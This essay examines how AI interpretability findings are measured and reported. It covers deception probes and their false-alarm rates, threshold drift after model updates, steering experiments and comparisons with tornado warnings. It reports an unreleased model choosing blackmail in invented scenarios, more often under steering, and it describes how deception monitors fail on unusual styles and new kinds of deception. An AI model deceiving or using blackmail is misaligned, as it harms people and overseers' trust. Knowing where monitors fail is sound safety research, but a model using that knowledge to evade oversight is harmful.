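A chart of the "desperate" feature rising before a blackmail threat looks much like the EPA's chart of lead in Americans' blood, because each has a line that anyone can follow. But the lead chart had much more evidence supporting it. The historical signs that held up best measured a physical quantity that changed over time and had a known normal value and a known link to harm, and other people repeated the measurements.

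| | Ozone over Antarctica | Lead in blood | Strontium-90 in baby teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal value | About 300 Dobson units | An average of 15.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976, and a CDC threshold of 25 for follow-up tests | Almost none before the bomb tests |
| Repeated by others | Ground stations and a satellite | Isotope experiments supported the national survey | Laboratories in Finland and Denmark |
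| Trend | Down about 40% from the 1960s to the mid-1980s | Down 37% in four years | Up threefold from 1951 to 1954 |
| Link to harm | More ultraviolet radiation gets through | Lower IQ scores in children with more lead | Clear for large doses of radiation, disputed for small ones |

The list also separates thalidomide from Bendectin, because birth defects rose above their normal rate as thalidomide spread but not as Bendectin did. But the list comes from a few famous cases, so an AI finding that fails one item could still be true, though it would be riskier to show to people who can't check it.

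### Checking findings from inside a model

An ozone reading of 180 units is low in any year and on any instrument. Feature strength has no standard unit, so Anthropic described the setting for its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration as ten times the feature's maximum. Developers can establish what is normal for a probe by running it on harmless texts, then set the alarm threshold so that, say, only 1% of those texts trigger it.

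That threshold may give a different false alarm rate after the model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that flag harmful requests in 18 comparisons before and after public updates to language models. They set each threshold for 1% false alarms and kept it fixed. In the first nine comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

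The probes could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a company that checked only the ranking would have noticed nothing. Similarly, if every thermometer in a hospital read three degrees too high, feverish patients would still have higher readings than healthy ones, but everyone would appear to have a fever. A probe's normal value is therefore known only for the model version on which it was measured.

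Some findings hold up when other researchers repeat the work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that a second team reproduced a published deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B before training similar probes on Chinese models. This was possible because Meta lets anyone download Llama. Outsiders can't reproduce a probe on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access.

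Trends are harder to state both plainly and accurately. An example that compares models of different sizes, not different dates, shows what can go wrong. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to tell honest answers from deceptive ones in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The probes were almost perfect on ordinary text. When the models answered in unusual styles, such as those of a pirate or a poet, the probes got worse, especially on the larger models, and on the largest they did no better than guessing.

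The narrow range of text used to train the first probes made it look as though larger models hide their lies better, a trend that could have made an alarming chart. When Kumar trained new probes on text in several styles, they worked almost perfectly on styles absent from their training, on both the largest model and a much smaller one.

The link to harm is the weakest point for probes that look for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't measure how well a detector works because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Safety researchers worry about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.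 A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two further difficulties. A model that lies inside a fictional scenario may only be playing a part, and a prompt can sometimes change what the model treats as true, so its false statement is arguably honest. They think researchers can learn more by varying what a model knows about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes, but this takes careful work for each example.

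In 29% to 41% of the examples that Kumar's data labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite instructions to lie. The probes scored these examples just as highly as the successful lies, so they may have detected an intention to deceive or merely the instruction to lie. Probes also transferred badly from one kind of deception to another. On the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies was tested on deception in which the model's answers contradicted its own estimated beliefs. It gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the deceptive one about 85% of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

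Probes that detect misuse are more clearly linked to harm, because people can read a request for help with an attack and agree that it is dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google found them useful and that they need very little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway. But probes trained on short texts failed on long ones.

### A warning light for lies

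*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compares an indicator of deception in an AI system to a car's "check engine" light. A driver can use the light without knowing anything about engines, and a mechanic can open the bonnet to check whether it was right. Checking whether an AI was being deceptive may be harder. The paper's probes were more than 90% accurate at best, and no better than chance on the smallest models. How often a warning is correct also depends on how rare the fault is.

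Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and a company runs it on 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are deceptive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. The error rates assumed here are realistic. Shire and Kim cite a published deception probe that missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset, at a threshold with 1% false alarms. With that probe, about 9% of the flags would be correct.

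A newspaper could write any of these headlines from the same table:

- Alarming: "AI caught lying in 10,890 conversations"
- Dismissive: "AI lie detector is wrong 92% of the time"
- Accurate: "AI lie detector finds 900 of 1,000 deceptive transcripts, along with 9,990 false alarms"

The alarming headline counts every flag as a lie, which gives about eleven times the real number of deceptive transcripts. The dismissive headline uses a figure that is true of the flagged transcripts but is worded as if it applied to every transcript. The probe classifies about 99% of all transcripts correctly, but that figure is also misleading, because a probe that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

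The flags are still useful, because about one in 12 flagged transcripts is deceptive, compared with one in 1,000 overall. If the company ran a second test with the same error rates on the flagged transcripts, 810 true flags and about 100 false ones would remain, so 89% would be right. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and a second probe trained on the same examples would probably repeat many of the first one's errors.

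Making the probe more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught all 1,000 deceptive transcripts, 9% of the transcripts it flagged would be deceptive, up from 8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%.

In practice, nobody knows in advance that 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. The company sees only 10,890 flags and has to work backwards. If *p* is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, the share flagged is

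0.9 × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 1.089% gives *p* = 0.1%, or 1,000 transcripts. But if the true false alarm rate is 1.05%, the same number of flags implies about 440 deceptive transcripts. If the rate is 1.089%, there are none. Shire and Kim found much larger shifts than these after ordinary updates. A company that reported how many lies its models told each month could therefore publish a large rise or fall when only the probe's error rate had changed.

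*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes between showing what information is present in a model's activations, which a probe can do, and showing that an alarm built on the probe is good enough to use. The bad headlines blur this distinction. Whether the alarm is good enough depends on the threshold, the setting and the consequences of mistakes.

### One steering result, worded three ways

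Steering avoids some of these problems because researchers change the feature themselves and compare the results. It creates others because people can be tempted to claim much more than the experiment supports. The table words one result from Anthropic's emotion study three ways, one for each rung of the causal ladder. The 72% figure comes from Goldenberg and Gross.

| Claim | Wording | Evidence it needs |
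|---|---|---|
| Correlation | "In one test, a pattern that researchers call 'desperate' became more active as the model decided on blackmail." | A record of the pattern during that test |
| Intervention | "In invented scenarios, an early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs, and in 72% when researchers strengthened 'desperate' and weakened 'calm'." | Many runs with and without the change |
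| Single case | "In this run, the model would not have chosen blackmail if the pattern had been weaker." | Repeated reruns of this conversation from just before the decision, with only the pattern changed |

The intervention sentence is long, but each part prevents a particular mistake. "Invented scenarios" and "unreleased" stop readers from applying the rates to the product they use. In the correlation sentence, the word "call" makes clear that "desperate" is a name somebody chose.

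The claim about a single case needs reruns because a language model's output is partly random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers restarted one conversation 100 times with the pattern left alone and 100 times with it suppressed, and that blackmail occurred in 80 of the first runs and 20 of the second. By the calculation used for thalidomide, at least 60 of the 80 blackmails, or 75%, would not have happened with the pattern suppressed. Researchers could then truthfully say that the pattern was probably necessary for the blackmail in the original run, if they also showed that suppressing an unrelated pattern did not have the same effect.

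### Practices that might keep a demonstration honest

A company that publishes a striking transcript can print beside it how often the behaviour occurred and how many scenarios the testers tried. The case for this is mostly arithmetic, as with the probe, and the evidence that readers use the rate is indirect. In the experiment on HPV vaccination, adding figures to a story made people feel more at risk, which doesn't show that they judged the risk correctly. Where the rate and its limits appear probably matters too, as The Decoder's key points showed.

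There is better evidence for running the same method on an untrained model, because researchers have caught false findings this way, such as the film-review probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The comparison also works on feature labels. Researchers often have an AI model write a label for each feature, then score how well the label predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores can look meaningful even for models filled with random numbers.

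That result covers the Pythia family of models, and the paper does not claim that the features of trained models are empty. The result still means that a high average score does not prove a feature is interesting. If a finding passes the comparison, the method has detected something the model learned, but the label could still be wrong.

Researchers can also repeat a finding on open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's emotion study on two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They compared human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is with the main way the emotion features differed from one another. The correlation was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, against 0.81 in Claude.

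This supports the original finding, but less strongly than it first appears, because van der Ben and colleagues reported the highest correlation across all layers, whereas the figure for Claude comes from one layer in the later part of the model. In Gemma, the match was strong in the early layers and collapsed in later ones. The second dimension, from calm to excited emotions, matched less well. Its correlation was at most 0.45, compared with 0.66 for Claude, and at most 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories. So some apparent properties of a model may depend on the stories researchers give it.

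Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the less surprising part, since Anthropic's own researchers thought that simpler tools might find a similar map in the stories, and left steering for later work. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every size across nine small open models. Some models also began to write Chinese characters or emoji, which suggests that the steering changed more than the emotion. Neither study tests whether steering toward "desperate" raises the rate of blackmail in Claude.

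Only outside replication on the same model could do that. The main obstacle is access. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need a model's internal numbers, which companies often keep private for their most powerful models. Anthropic also did not release the code for its emotion study, so van der Ben and colleagues had to reconstruct the method from the description. The history of fine-particle research suggests a way round this. The Harvard researchers let the Health Effects Institute check records they would not publish. An AI company could similarly let an outside team run one agreed experiment on its model without releasing the model.

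Developers could also chart one measurement across successive versions of a model, as the EPA did for lead over several years. Shire and Kim show how to make this less risky. They ran the same set of harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% again set off the alarm. In the first nine comparisons, this returned the false alarm rate to its target without new labels. Scientists had similar trouble measuring slow trends with NASA's ozone satellite.

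Resetting the threshold fixes only the rate of false alarms. A company would also need new examples of deception to check whether the probe still catches 90% of them, and Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone has good enough examples even for today's models.

### Alarmism and false alarms

A warning is alarmist if it claims more than its evidence supports, whether or not the danger arrives. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but a forecaster who sees a one in four chance of a tornado is right to tell people to take shelter. The headline about 10,890 lies would be alarmist even if AI deception later did enormous damage, because the flags did not support it.

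People who worry about exaggerated AI warnings often assume that false alarms make the public ignore later warnings. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. Tornado warnings are useful for studying it because official records show how many were false alarms in each county.

Some evidence supports the idea that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compares casualties across parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report the economists' estimate that a high regional rate makes deaths and injuries 29% to 40% more likely. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a forecaster says he has "no doubt" that false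 alarms killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. But casualties are an indirect measure, because they don't show whether victims heard a warning and ignored it.

Trainor's team surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area. People's impressions of how often warnings were false were not clearly related to the actual rate in their county, and they disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. Even so, the actual rate predicted how they responded. A rate that people misjudge seems unlikely to affect them, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of this result.

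*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, that the actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act, perhaps because those who pay close attention to warnings notice more of the false ones. But the surveys could easily have missed an effect, because there was limited variation in false alarm rates. On average, 87% to 88% of the tornado warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false.

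Other studies that Lim and colleagues review are just as divided. In one, fewer false alarms did not significantly change how people responded to winter weather warnings. In another, false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future tornadoes, but so did tornadoes that came without a warning. Forecasters who issue fewer warnings have fewer false alarms but usually miss more storms. After 2012 the service reduced its false alarms, but over the same years it detected a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less notice of them.

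The effect may be stronger when the same alarm repeatedly goes off falsely in the same place. Nautilus spoke to residents of Carnation, where a warning siren had done this many times. One said she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably a mistake. According to a briefing note from the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023), openness by the responsible agencies can reduce this kind of scepticism.

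Tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to warnings about AI. Sheltering from a storm takes little time, and people soon know whether the storm came. Acting on a warning about AI may mean delaying a product for months, and it may take years to learn whether the warning was justified. Tornado warnings also have no opponent like the tobacco companies, which spent decades amplifying doubts about cancer research. A false alarm about AI may therefore do more harm than the tornado studies suggest, but we can't tell from those studies how much more.

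### Who should see the findings

People who agree on all this can still disagree about what to show, and to whom. Some think that only visceral results reach policymakers, which was the reason an Anthropic team member gave for the blackmail test. There is some historical support for this view, since the newspaper story about thalidomide and the Hugging Face break-in both moved politicians whom earlier warnings had not. But both involved real events, whereas a steering demonstration is staged. Officials also don't always need a victim or a drama. Blood-lead data helped to reverse a decision at the EPA, and the state legislators in Schiff and Schiff's experiment responded to expert information about as much as to stories.

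Others fear that a single exaggerated demonstration will discredit the careful ones. For this reason, Benedick kept his delegation from overstating the ozone science. In the probe example, a critic could use the table alone to show that eleven of every twelve reported lies were false alarms. The tornado studies give mixed evidence that this fear is justified for the general public. It is probably better founded for specialists, who check claims and whose colleagues in a legislature follow their lead. But a careful statement may get no attention at all. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several prominent warnings from experts.

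A different answer is to give the findings to people who can check them. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should decide who will use a finding and present it accordingly, with detailed analyses for developers and summaries of the whole system for policymakers and auditors. They judge such work by whether it helps regulators and safety teams to act. They also want non-experts to be able to understand the results, and do not propose withholding anything from the public.

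A stricter version of this view would give interpretability results to auditors and not to the public. Unlike a newspaper reader, an auditor can ask for the false alarm rate, rerun the method on an untrained model and reset a threshold after an update. But auditors cannot yet answer the question that matters most to everybody else, whether a model is free of dangerous mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues write that verifying this is largely unsolved, even for models that anyone can download. If the public saw only a verdict, it also could not tell a thorough audit from a weak one.

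The thalidomide case supports both sides of this argument. Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the American market by reading the company's evidence closely, but Congress tightened the rules on trials only after the *Washington Post* reported what she had done.
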